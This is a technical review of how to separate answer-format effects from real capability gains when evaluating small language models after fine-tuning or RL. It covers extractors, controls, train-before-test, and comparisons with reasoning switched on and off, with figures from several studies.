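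The prompt can change the share just as much. In Lyu's pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version, most of the gain came from answering at all, and the request for a boxed letter replaced the template's default system message. The gain on MMLU was 18.0 points with a box-only extractor and 12.4 with the second extractor, so the format share was 31%. With the two prompts in the main study, the share for this pair on MMLU was 88% and 86%. The pilot also used different questions and half the token limit, and the shorter limit could itself have left more responses unfinished.

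The method fails when the original model doesn't state answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B nearly always ran on to the token limit, so the second extractor could find very few answers. For one trained version of this model, the extraction rate was between 82% and 98%. Subtracting the two scores would produce a huge apparent gain in answers, although the original model's score is almost no evidence of its ability to answer the questions. Lyu excluded this pair. Including it and the others that failed the extraction-rate condition would have lowered the pooled share from 82% to 36%. Since no extractor can recover unstated answers, an evaluator in this position has to fix the stop tokens or the prompt and generate new responses.

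Training can also change a model's responses so that the second extractor finds an answer in fewer of them. In a pilot on 100 questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell 19 points with the second extractor, did not change with one box-only extractor, and rose 5 points with the other. The second extractor found an answer in 80 of the original model's responses but only 53 of the trained model's. On those responses, the two models were about equally accurate, at 74% for the original and 75% for the trained model.

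Even a sensible second extractor can be wrong about a single comparison. Lyu repeated part of the analysis with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor as the second extractor. Over 18 comparisons the pooled format shares were close, at 83% and 86%, but in 5 of the 18 the two extractors disagreed about whether the trained model had improved. These errors largely cancelled out in the pooled total. An evaluator with one pair of models and one benchmark has no other comparisons to offset an error, so it's worth trying two second extractors with different rules and reading the responses where they disagree.

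The evaluator can measure the original extractor's extraction rate before any training. If the rate is low, a later gain could come almost entirely from format. On Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice responses outside mathematics, the rate was 6% for simple-evals' extractor, 31% for one of the box-only extractors and 92% for Qwen2.5-Math's.

### Strict and lenient scoring on the training task

Format gains also occur on the task a model was trained for. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, researchers trained chat models with GRPO on GSM8K problems and tested them on new ones. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs, and the reward required it there. A strict scorer read only the answer after the hash signs. A lenient scorer also used that answer if there was one, and otherwise took the last number in the response.

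| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 | 101% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.8 | +4.1 | 80% |

Three of the four models still gained 4 or 5 points under lenient scoring, and their gains were similar under Math-Verify, a program that searches the whole response. So training apparently improved their answers a little. The OLMo gain is the most convincing because it appeared in three training runs.

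The last number in a response can be an intermediate result, so the researchers asked two people to judge 625 responses from three of their experiments. The judges recorded each response's final answer before seeing the key, then checked whether it was correct. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they put the gain between 2 and 5 points, depending on how unclear responses are counted. The 95% interval ran from −27 to +30 points, so the human check can't confirm that the answers improved, but it does establish that the strict gain was at least 34 points too large.

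Rewording the prompt removed most of the problem before training, raising the 1.5B model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. With the new prompt, the strict gain from training fell to 20.1 points, while the lenient gain was still about 4.

The choice of format had an equally large effect. With boxed answers in both the prompt and the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained only 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 in the matching experiment with hash signs. It was already good at writing boxes. SmolLM2 wasn't good at either format, and it gained about 30 points with each. Removing the hash signs from the reward, while still rewarding correct answers, cut Qwen's strict gain from 62.7 points to 7.3 on average over three training runs. (Later experiments with rewards for format alone ask the opposite question.)

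### Extractors that create false differences

A faulty extractor can produce a large score change without any training. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five chat models with 3B to 7.6B parameters on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The scorer took each response's first character as the answer, which suits a prompt that asks for only a letter. But one prompt asked the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. The responses tended to begin with words like "Let" or "The", and the scorer's fallback search for a letter on its own line usually failed too.

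| ARC-Challenge accuracy | Four other prompts, average | Step by step, first character | Step by step, pattern search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

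Karmakar and Chatterjee write that four of the five models fell below the 25% expected from guessing, but all five did in their results. They recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy by searching the responses for phrases such as "Final answer:", and 102.7% by adding "Final answer:" to each response and making the model choose one of the four letters. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the first is the average recovery divided by the average loss, while the second is the average of each model's percentage. The first would be 95.3% if it were calculated the same way as the second.

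Only the pattern search is a second extractor in the sense used here, because it reads the model's existing output. Forcing a letter makes the model generate again, so it also gets answers from responses that never reached one, and some of those answers will be correct by chance. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes repeated a letter until it hit the 256-token limit, and the pattern search picked up an early repetition. This was the search's worst failure, and forcing a letter avoided it. An evaluator using only the pattern search might have concluded that reasoning lowered this model's score by nearly 19 points.

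A score below chance is therefore a good reason to read some responses before interpreting anything. *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) compares the researchers' own GRPO-trained 1B model to others of about that size, counting only exact matches as correct. Two of the others scored zero on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, which the paper attributes to failures to follow instructions. A 1B Llama model scored 16.8%, well below chance, and the GRPO-trained model scored 65.8%. Much of that 49-point lead could be due to answer format. On ARC-Challenge, the order reversed, with the GRPO-trained model scoring 22.4% and Llama 49.9%. Format could also explain that loss, since 22.4% is below chance for four options.

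A false difference doesn't always produce such a suspicious score. The 29.8-point false lead in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which came from reading the last option mentioned, was about 18 times its standard error. A significance test would have made it look more convincing, and the researchers did believe the result and write it up before withdrawing it. They fixed the scorer by making it read the requested answer line first and search the rest of the response only if that line was missing. They say that this removed the false lead, but they don't report the lead that remained. (Their models have 21 to 36 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token, so they aren't small by the definition used here.)

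The same scorer also misread Greek numbers. In Greek, 114.200 means one hundred and fourteen thousand two hundred, but the scorer read it as 114.2. It marked five correct answers out of 1,100 wrong this way, which lowered the score by less than half a point. The scorer also turned the Greek decimal 3,5 into 35, which is more worrying because it could have made the scorer accept a wrong answer. Running both extractors on a short list of hand-written answers, in every number format the models use, would catch mistakes like these.

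### When the format is worth scoring

A format gain is still a real change in the model. If a team's software reads only boxed answers, its users would see the 30.6-point gain in the ARC-Challenge example. The team should then ask whether changing the software or the prompt would have produced the same improvement with less work.

Leaving out an answer box is a failure to follow instructions only if the prompt asked for one. In that case, the evaluator can separately report the share of responses that contain the requested format. If the prompt didn't ask for a box, a score that penalises its absence measures only whether the model's usual format matches the extractor.

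Even a high share may reflect a habit from training. In *Learned Reporting Preferences*, training on boxed answers usually made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to use hash signs when asked, so it's worth also testing each model with a format it wasn't trained on. On GSM8K, the responses still seem to have contained the answers. The interaction between training format and requested format averaged 42.7 points under strict scoring but −0.2 points when Math-Verify searched the whole response.

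A response can use the requested format and still put the wrong value in it. The researchers also gave MATH-500 problems to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to use hash signs. In 67 of 500 responses, the model put the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one of these, it worked out −50 and then wrote 50 after the hash signs. An extractor that looks for a box first would count all 67 as correct, but software that reads the requested line would get the wrong value each time.

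## Measuring what answer-format fine-tuning taught

Some of the improvement from answer-format SFT may remain after a second extractor removes the format gain. That remainder isn't necessarily new knowledge, because this training changes several things about a model at once.

### What short answers can teach

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a small model on multiple-choice questions that all end with "The answer is B", or the same sentence with another letter. The model learns where to put its letter, which shows up as a higher extraction rate. It also learns to stop, because every example ends with a stop token, so fewer responses should hit the token limit. It may pick up new habits in choosing letters, and it may learn something about the subject. (Short answers can also teach a model to skip its working, which usually lowers scores on mathematics.)

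A preference for certain answer letters is the easiest of these to miss. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that small models have a particularly strong bias towards option A. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and picks A on all the others, where A is right for 15% of those. It scores 40 + 9 = 49%. If SFT teaches it only to spread its guesses evenly over four letters, it scores 40 + 15 = 55%, a gain of 6 points with no new knowledge. No extractor can detect this change, because every answer was already readable before SFT.

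The remedy is to ask each question four times and rotate the options so that the correct one appears once in each position. Both versions of the imaginary model then score 55%.

### Four controls

Each of these controls changes or removes one ingredient of the training, or changes the test:

| Control | What it means if the gain is just as large | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt, no training | A better prompt would have been enough | Examples can confuse a small model |
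| SFT on the same format with unrelated questions | The subject of the training questions didn't matter | Unrelated questions can still teach test-taking skills |
| SFT on the same questions with shuffled answers | Correct training answers didn't matter | Shuffling can make the model worse |
| A test in a format not used in training | The gain doesn't depend on the trained format | The model may be bad at the new format |

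The first three controls are easiest to interpret when they reproduce the gain. If one doesn't, the model might have learned something from what that control left out, or the control itself might have harmed the model.

If the evaluator shuffles the answers, so that each question gets another question's letter, about a quarter of the letters will still be right by chance. Using only wrong letters would be worse, because the model could learn to avoid the correct option. But the longer a model trains on shuffled letters, the more it learns that the letter is unrelated to the question. Proper SFT would then beat shuffled SFT even if proper SFT had taught no facts. The evaluator should therefore keep the shuffled run short and compare the resulting model with both the original model and the properly trained one.

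The answers in the unrelated-question control should match those in the real training set in wording, length and letter frequencies. The same person or model should write both sets, since a change of writer can matter more than a change of subject.

A test in a new format has a different weakness, because a model can know a fact and still fail a particular kind of question about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a model through its original training. The model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It became competent at judging whether a statement was true only in the third stage of training. An evaluator who used true-or-false questions to check a gain in multiple choice could wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing. It's safer to choose a format that the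 original model already handles well.

### Ten training examples

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran several of these controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They fine-tuned it for 20 passes over ten mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions written by the chat-trained version of the model. They then repeated the training with solutions damaged in different ways. The last column compares each average gain with the gain from correct solutions.

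| Ten training examples | MATH-500 | Average of five tests | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% | 37.8% | |
| Correct solutions | 81.2% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 79.2% | 62.6% | 94% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 69.8% | 52.4% | 56% |
| Garbled text | 64.4% | 51.6% | 53% |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4% | 46.7% | 34% |
| Final answers only | 16.8% | 8.3% | below the original |

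The 49.8% improvement that Yang and colleagues report on MATH-500 is relative, and the absolute gain is 27 percentage points. When they repeated the training with five different sets of ten correct examples, the average score was 81.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the choice of examples made little difference.

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from imitating a format, not from better reasoning. Ten problems are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, and the result with wrong answers is strong evidence that their correctness hardly mattered. But by "format" they mean the whole step-by-step solution, including the boxed answer at the end. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of working through a problem, stopping on time, and boxing the answer, and they report accuracy without extraction rates.

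The content of the solutions also mattered. Garbling the text or reordering the steps lost nearly half of the gain, and mismatched solutions left the model below its original score on MATH-500. The paper describes mismatched solutions as reasoning that doesn't match the final answer, so it's unclear how they differ from solutions with wrong answers. The averages hide some odd results. On the College Math test, mismatched solutions raised the score from 21.6% to 45.1%, almost as much as correct ones, while reordered steps raised it by only 0.2 points. Repeating the runs would show whether these differences are stable.

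The ten examples with only final answers probably taught the model to answer without working anything out, so the poor result from training on them doesn't mean that answer format is unimportant.

For the prompt-only control, Yang and colleagues gave the original model two solved examples. Its score rose from 16.6% to 29.8% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but fell from 57.7% to 28.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They take this as evidence that SFT works better than examples in the prompt. But the GSM8K score may well have dropped because the model kept writing after its answer, or answered in a form that the scorer can't read. The baselines also differ from those in the main experiment. The original model scores 37.5% on College Math in this comparison and 21.6% in the main experiment, so SFT's gain on that test is either 10.4 or 26.3 points.

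A low baseline probably inflates the MATH-500 gain too. The 54.2% baseline is close to the score that Wu and colleagues measured for this model with its official template. They measured 72.2% without the template, and from that baseline the gain from ten examples would be 9 points, though the two laboratories' test conditions may differ in other ways.

Yang and colleagues also trained other models on the ten correct examples and averaged six tests:

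| Model | Before | After ten examples | Developers' chat-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 11.2% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9% | 10.2% | 37.8% |

They suggest that weaker models can't absorb a format from so few examples. But the training may simply have had little effect on DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose scores on four of the six tests were identical to one decimal place before and after. Every model had the same low learning rate. If the training doesn't change a model's output, it can't show how much learning the format adds to the score. Comparing extraction rates before and after training would have shown whether DeepSeek-Math-7B's output changed.

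The score depended much more on which model wrote the solutions than on how many there were. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model with a long-winded style, lowered its six-test average from 34.5% to 31.2%. Training it on ten by its own chat-trained version raised the average to 57.3%. With solutions by the chat-trained version, two examples from each source gave an average of 62.4% on four tests, ten gave 65.3% and 2,500 gave 64.2%. A gain that is complete after so few examples is more likely to come from a learned habit than from new knowledge.

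### The 4B model that scored zero

The original Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 in *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers*, the lowest baseline in this literature. For this study, Igor Strozzi tested models on logical fallacies, cognitive biases and similar topics, with and without a five-step procedure in the prompt. On 167 of the 200 tasks, the scorer accepted only an answer on a line beginning "ANSWER:". Strozzi fine-tuned each model on 353 worked solutions that ended with such a line, and later had a large model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge every response regardless of format.

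| Qwen3.5-4B | Strict, before SFT | Strict, after SFT | Lenient, before SFT | Lenient, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the procedure | 0% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| With the procedure | 0% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 98.5% |

With the procedure, the gain shrinks from 88 points to 14.5, which would make the format share 84%. But Strozzi generated new responses from the original model for the lenient test, so this isn't quite a rescoring. The missing line also can't fully explain the original model's score of zero, because the other 33 tasks had free-form answers that went to the judge from the start, and the model got no credit for those either. Something else may have gone wrong in the first run. The smaller original models didn't have this problem, scoring 62.5% at 0.8B and 68.5% at 2B under strict scoring without the procedure.

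The remaining 14.5-point gain takes the model from 168 correct answers to 197. The trained model missed only three questions, so at worst it lost three that the original got right and gained 32. Even in that case, the exact McNemar p-value is below one in a million. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave similar scores. The trained model therefore does answer more of these questions correctly, although there was only one training run.

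It is less certain what the models learned from SFT. Strozzi argues that if SFT taught only the answer format, it would help equally with and without the procedure in the prompt, but it helped more with the procedure, by an extra 7.0 points at 0.8B, 4.0 at 2B and 7.5 at 4B. Testing for an interaction between training and prompt is the right kind of comparison, but protocol alignment could produce the same pattern. Every training prompt included the procedure, so only the test with the procedure matches the training. The trained 4B model referred to a "skill block" in 35 of its 200 responses to prompts that contained none. Strozzi acknowledges that the study lacks the most useful control, SFT on 353 general examples by the same writer.

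The strict scorer also ranked two models incorrectly. With the procedure, it gave the fine-tuned 2B model 82.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much more capable model that had not been trained to write the line, 80.0%. When Opus judged the same stored responses, Haiku scored 98.5% and the 2B model 91.5%.

### Learning from the options alone

SFT can also teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions without understanding them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without ever showing it the question. They tested it on items that it hadn't trained on:

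| Benchmark | Expected from guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag whose creators tried to reduce this problem. They checked it by prompting models, but fine-tuning finds patterns that prompting doesn't. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% without the question before any fine-tuning. Training added 18 points, all from shortcuts that don't require the question. Chandak and colleagues link the weakness of MMLU-Pro to its extra wrong options, many of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

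Testing on held-out questions from the same benchmark won't detect this shortcut, though it is the usual safeguard against memorisation. The same people or models wrote the wrong options for those questions, so a model that learned the shortcut would score higher on them without knowing more about the subject. Detecting the shortcut requires questions from a different source or a different test format.

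The figures don't show how often models use these shortcuts in a normal test, because a model that can see the question may not rely on them, as Chandak and colleagues point out. Some of the accuracy also comes from lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random whenever it had no usable shortcut, a score of 41% on MMLU-Pro would mean that it had one on about 34% of the questions.

To check a particular SFT gain, the evaluator can hide the questions and test both the original and the fine-tuned model on the options alone. If the fine-tuned model gains as much this way as it does on the full test, the full gain is suspect. The evaluator can also hide the options and have the model write its own answer, which another model compares with the key. This works only for questions that make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues tried it on hard mathematics problems, where a program could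 verify the answers. A 1.7B Qwen3 model grading the written answers had an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1 with the program. Multiple-choice results on the same problems had an agreement score of only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

### Training every model before the test

An evaluator can give every model the same training in the test format and then compare them, rather than estimate how much such training helped one model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed this after comparing 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for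 MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test. They infer that the newer models had led mainly because they had more practice at this kind of task.

To check the method, they deliberately gave some of the older models an unfair advantage by fine-tuning them on the task data. This put those models ahead of their counterparts without this fine-tuning by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Further training for both groups reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

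Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means the same order. They say the results measure each model's potential after adaptation, and recommend ordinary testing for anyone who plans to use a model as it is.

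Good training data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points. Their alternative uses the test questions themselves, with almost no answers, in two stages:

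1. Train the model with GRPO on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Sample 32 answers to each test question, reward those that match the most common answer, and train on these rewards.

The first stage can be essential. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a medical diagnosis test, because giving the same answer every time guarantees that the responses agree.

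Wang and Heckel applied both stages to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to a range of models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned models' average lead of 27.07 points almost vanished. For a 3B Llama model and its RL-trained version, the gap on MATH-500 fell from 49.4 points to 5.75. DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on a much larger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

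The gaps before alignment come from scores in the original papers, while Wang and Heckel tested all the aligned models themselves. Part of the reduction may therefore come from testing every model the same way. The Llama base model's published score was 0.6%, and it scored 40.5% after alignment. The low published score more likely reflects a mismatched prompt or unreadable answers than an inability to solve any of the problems.

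### Whether the extra training adds capability

This preparation may teach the original model the same skill that the fine-tuned model had already learned, which would close the gap even if the fine-tuning had produced a real improvement. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the preparation uses 600,000 mathematics problems.

The experiment with a deliberate advantage can't rule out that the task data taught mathematics, because the treated models would then have learned it first and the others would have caught up later, with the same result. A test that involved no extra training gives better evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rescored MMLU by the probability each model gave to the text of an answer, without listing the options, and the newer models' lead dropped from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8. Rewriting ARC and HellaSwag as lettered multiple choice created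 leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points where there had been almost none. So on these tests, the newer models seem to have been better at choosing letters, not more knowledgeable. There is no equivalent check for GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text before the extra training, and found that this predicted the model's benchmark ranking afterwards. The training therefore seems to bring out differences that already existed. This is reassuring for comparisons between unrelated base models, but less so for comparisons between a model and its own fine-tuned version, where the question is whether the extra training helped the original catch up by teaching it something new.

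Wang and Heckel's method uses far less outside information, but it is still reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 12 of 32 attempts and no wrong answer more than 5 times. The most common answer is correct, so training on it can raise the model's accuracy on that question from 38% to nearly 100% without anyone supplying the answer. When the most common answer is wrong, training lowers accuracy instead. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where the scores were almost the same. The benefit was therefore not limited to the practised questions, but this test can't rule out a real improvement in problem solving, which would also carry over to the other half.

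An original model that answers more new questions correctly after this preparation has made a capability gain by the definition used so far. Wang and Heckel show that many published fine-tuning methods add little beyond what a model can achieve by practising on unlabelled questions. That is a serious criticism of those methods, but the fine-tuned models may still have been better than the originals as released.

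The amount of preparation helps separate the two explanations. If ten examples with wrong answers close the gap, new knowledge is a poor explanation. If the gap closes only gradually over many thousands of correct examples, the model is probably learning a skill, even if that skill is just matching answers to letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the gradual pattern in small models on MMLU. Before the preparation, models began to beat guessing at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. This threshold fell steadily as the models saw more examples, and after 64,000 it was close to the scale of Pythia 410M. An evaluator can test several checkpoints saved during the preparation and publish the whole curve, along with the score from before it began.

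## Comparing answers with and without explicit reasoning

Fine-tuning can teach a model to skip its working if the training answers are short, or to write more if they are long solutions. The evaluator tests whether the working improves the answers by comparing the same model with explicit reasoning on and off, but this switch changes several things at once.

Explicit reasoning is meant to give a model more computation before it answers. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately chooses its answer letter in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, it gets 200 more passes, and each one can build on what it has already written.

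Explicit reasoning also changes the length and format of the output, which can change the score even if the extra computation is useless. Longer output is more likely to hit the token limit. The answer can also be harder to extract, as when a first-character scorer put five models below chance. But if only the reasoning prompt specifies an answer line, answers will be easier to extract with reasoning, which biases the comparison in favor of reasoning.

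### Running the comparison

1. Load the same weights for both modes and change only the reasoning instruction or the model's built-in thinking mode. Read some outputs to check that the switch worked.
2. End both prompts with the same instruction about the answer, such as putting the letter on the last line after four hash signs.
3. Give both modes the same generous token limit. If doubling it changes the score, the original limit was too low.
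4. Score both modes with an extractor that can read both, and count three kinds of failure separately.

| Failure | What the evaluator sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning | Reasoning is on, but nothing comes before the answer | Training taught the model to answer directly |
| Unfinished output | The output reaches the token limit without a stop token | The limit is too low, or the model is repeating itself |
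| Unreadable answer | The output ends normally, but the extractor finds no answer | The model left out the answer line |

Responses can be invalid for different reasons, each needing a different remedy, and a single count of "invalid" responses would hide this. Raising the token limit, for example, doesn't help a model that is stuck in a loop. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave coding problems to a 30B model. About 63% of its attempts ran past 8,192 tokens, and 41% were still going at 16,384. They concluded that raising the limit further would make no difference.

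### Changed answers and repaired format

Once both modes have answered the same questions, the evaluator can split the difference between their scores using a method from *The Calibration Floor*. The researchers designed it for models that revise their own answers, but the arithmetic works for any two responses to the same question:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

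The content term covers questions with a readable answer both times. It is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The recovered term is the share of correct answers that are readable only the second time, and the lost term is the share that were readable only the first time. In this invented example, reasoning raises a model's score on 500 questions from 40% to 50%:

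| Readable answer | Questions | Effect of reasoning | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both modes | 380 | 60 go from wrong to right, 35 from right to wrong | +5 |
| Only with reasoning | 80 | 45 correct answers appear | +9 |
| Only without reasoning | 30 | 20 correct answers disappear | −4 |
| In neither mode | 10 | None | 0 |

The three terms add up to 10 points, but only 5 of those points come from answers that visibly changed. The exact McNemar test on those 95 changes gives a p-value of about 0.01.

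The 9 points from newly readable answers are ambiguous because, in direct mode, the model may have given the right answer in a form the extractor missed, or it may not have reached an answer. To test this, the evaluator can make the model choose a permitted answer after each saved response from both modes. *The Calibration Floor* did this for 14 combinations of model and task. With every answer readable, the total effect of revision moved a median of 71% of the way towards the content term. As with the forced letters on ARC-Challenge, these forced choices can't prove what the original text meant.

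The 5 points may also be biased, because the questions with two readable answers are not a random sample. If the model runs out of tokens while reasoning about hard questions, those questions drop out of the content term, and reasoning will look better than it is.

A score gain alone doesn't show that reasoning improved the answers. The evidence for that is a net gain in content under the procedure above that persists under forced choice, when the model has to give a readable answer to every question. If the gain comes from newly readable answers and disappears under forced choice, it supports only the claim that more answers became readable.

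In the self-revision experiments, revision seemed to make the models worse when the prompts tended to cut off the second answer. After the researchers repaired the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, and revision seemed to help. The content term was small both times. In 12 combinations with enough unreadable first answers to test, format effects were larger than content effects ($p = 0.0017$).

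Real changes were more common in the smallest models. The odds that revision changed a readable answer, or made a correct one wrong, were 16 to 21 times as high in the 0.8B and 2B models as in the 4B to 12B models. The study covers only a few models, so size may not be the only reason.

### Short reasoning with a fixed answer line

Some prompts ask for reasoning and forbid it at the same time. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, the original ARC-Challenge prompts requested step-by-step thinking but allowed only a letter as output. This may be why asking Qwen3-8B to reason lowered its score to 31.2%. The researchers then tried a prompt that allowed up to four short steps and required the letter on a separate last line after four hash signs. They tested both versions on 500 questions, with and without solved examples, and averaged four models:

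| ARC-Challenge prompt | Strict score | Second parser | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 57.9% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning, fixed last line | 89.3% | 92.0% | 7.4% |
| Solved examples, letter only | 63.8% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| Solved examples, short reasoning, fixed last line | 82.3% | 85.8% | 9.9% |

Without solved examples, the new prompt gains 31.4 points under strict scoring and 19.1 with the second parser, so format accounts for 39% of the gain. With solved examples, the gains are 18.5 and 16.2 points, and format accounts for 12%. The researchers conclude that both reasoning and format compliance contributed. The results support no stronger conclusion, because the new prompt changed both the room for reasoning and the answer line. A prompt that asks for a direct answer on the same last line would show how much of the remaining 19.1 points came from the reasoning.

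The rate of missing answers rose with the new prompt, perhaps because the study limited ARC-Challenge responses to 256 tokens. That rate doesn't include answers that the extractor misread. On a smaller set of 238 questions with the original reasoning prompt, Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B model, scored 29.4% under strict scoring and 81.9% under lenient scoring. The strict extractor found an answer in every response, so it must often have picked the wrong letter from the reasoning. If the gap was similar on the 500 questions, this model alone accounts for about 13 of the 15 points between the two parsers in the first row. Phi-4-Reasoning and one of the other three models have well over 8B parameters, so the averages are a poor guide to small models.

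### A model trained to reason and its twin

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the effect of explicit reasoning by fine-tuning two copies of a 1B-parameter Gemma model to decide whether a document supports a claim. Both copies were trained on the same examples with the same settings, but one, ThinknCheck-1B, learned to write a short rationale before answering yes or no, while the other learned to answer immediately. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50.

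| Balanced accuracy | LLMAggreFact (general claims) | SciFact (scientific claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct answer | 55.7 | |
| Original model, asked to reason | 51.4 | |
| Twin trained without reasoning | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck-1B | 78.1 | 64.7 |

Asking the original model to reason lowered its score by 4.3 points, while the model trained on rationales scored 20.6 points higher than the twin. Rao and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the result and causes the improvement on scientific claims.

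The SciFact comparison is weak evidence for this. The twin's score of 21.7 is far below what it would get by answering yes every time, so it must have systematically given the wrong answer or failed to give a readable one. If it guessed at random whenever its answer was readable, only about 43% of its answers were readable. The 43-point gap could therefore be largely due to formatting failures, and a count of unreadable answers would show whether it is.

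The LLMAggreFact result is more convincing, but the twin that answers directly looks undertrained. After fine-tuning on the task, it scored 57.5, only 1.8 points above the original model. AlignScore, a 355-million-parameter system that writes no reasoning, scored 70.4 on the same test, so a 1B model that answers directly could probably score higher than the twin did. The shared training settings may have suited long rationales better than one-word answers.

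ThinknCheck-1B also had richer training data than its twin, which was trained only on the labels. Its rationales came from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model. Training on them may have improved its ability to find relevant information in a document, whether or not it writes a rationale during the test. One check would be to make ThinknCheck-1B answer without a rationale, although it was never trained to do that. Another would be to train a third copy to write the same rationales *after* its answer. If that copy did as well, the improvement would not depend on writing the rationale before the answer.

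The advantage from rationales nearly vanished on GSMClaims, a set of 2,634 arithmetic claims. ThinknCheck-1B scored 52.2% and the version without rationales scored 49.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Rao and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest with medium-length rationales. Very short rationales were associated with too many "yes" answers, and very long ones with too many "no" answers. They do not conclude that length caused these differences, since harder claims may need longer rationales.

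### When training changes the switch

A thinking mode that worked before fine-tuning may not work afterwards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compared three ways to fine-tune a 36B Qwen model on Greek data. About half of the 118,000 examples contained reasoning.

| Training recipe | Average score | Empty reasoning | No answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples in one phase | 66.1% | 23.6% | 12% |
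| Reasoning examples first, then the full mixture | 64.4–69.9% | 0–1.3% | 33–40% |
| Reasoning examples only | 73.6% | 0% | 2–12% |

The one-phase model had learned to answer directly even with thinking switched on, leaving the reasoning trace empty on nearly a quarter of the questions. Both modes would answer those questions directly, so comparing them would understate the benefit of reasoning. If reasoning added 10 points wherever it occurred and the empty traces were spread evenly, the measured benefit would be only 7.6 points.

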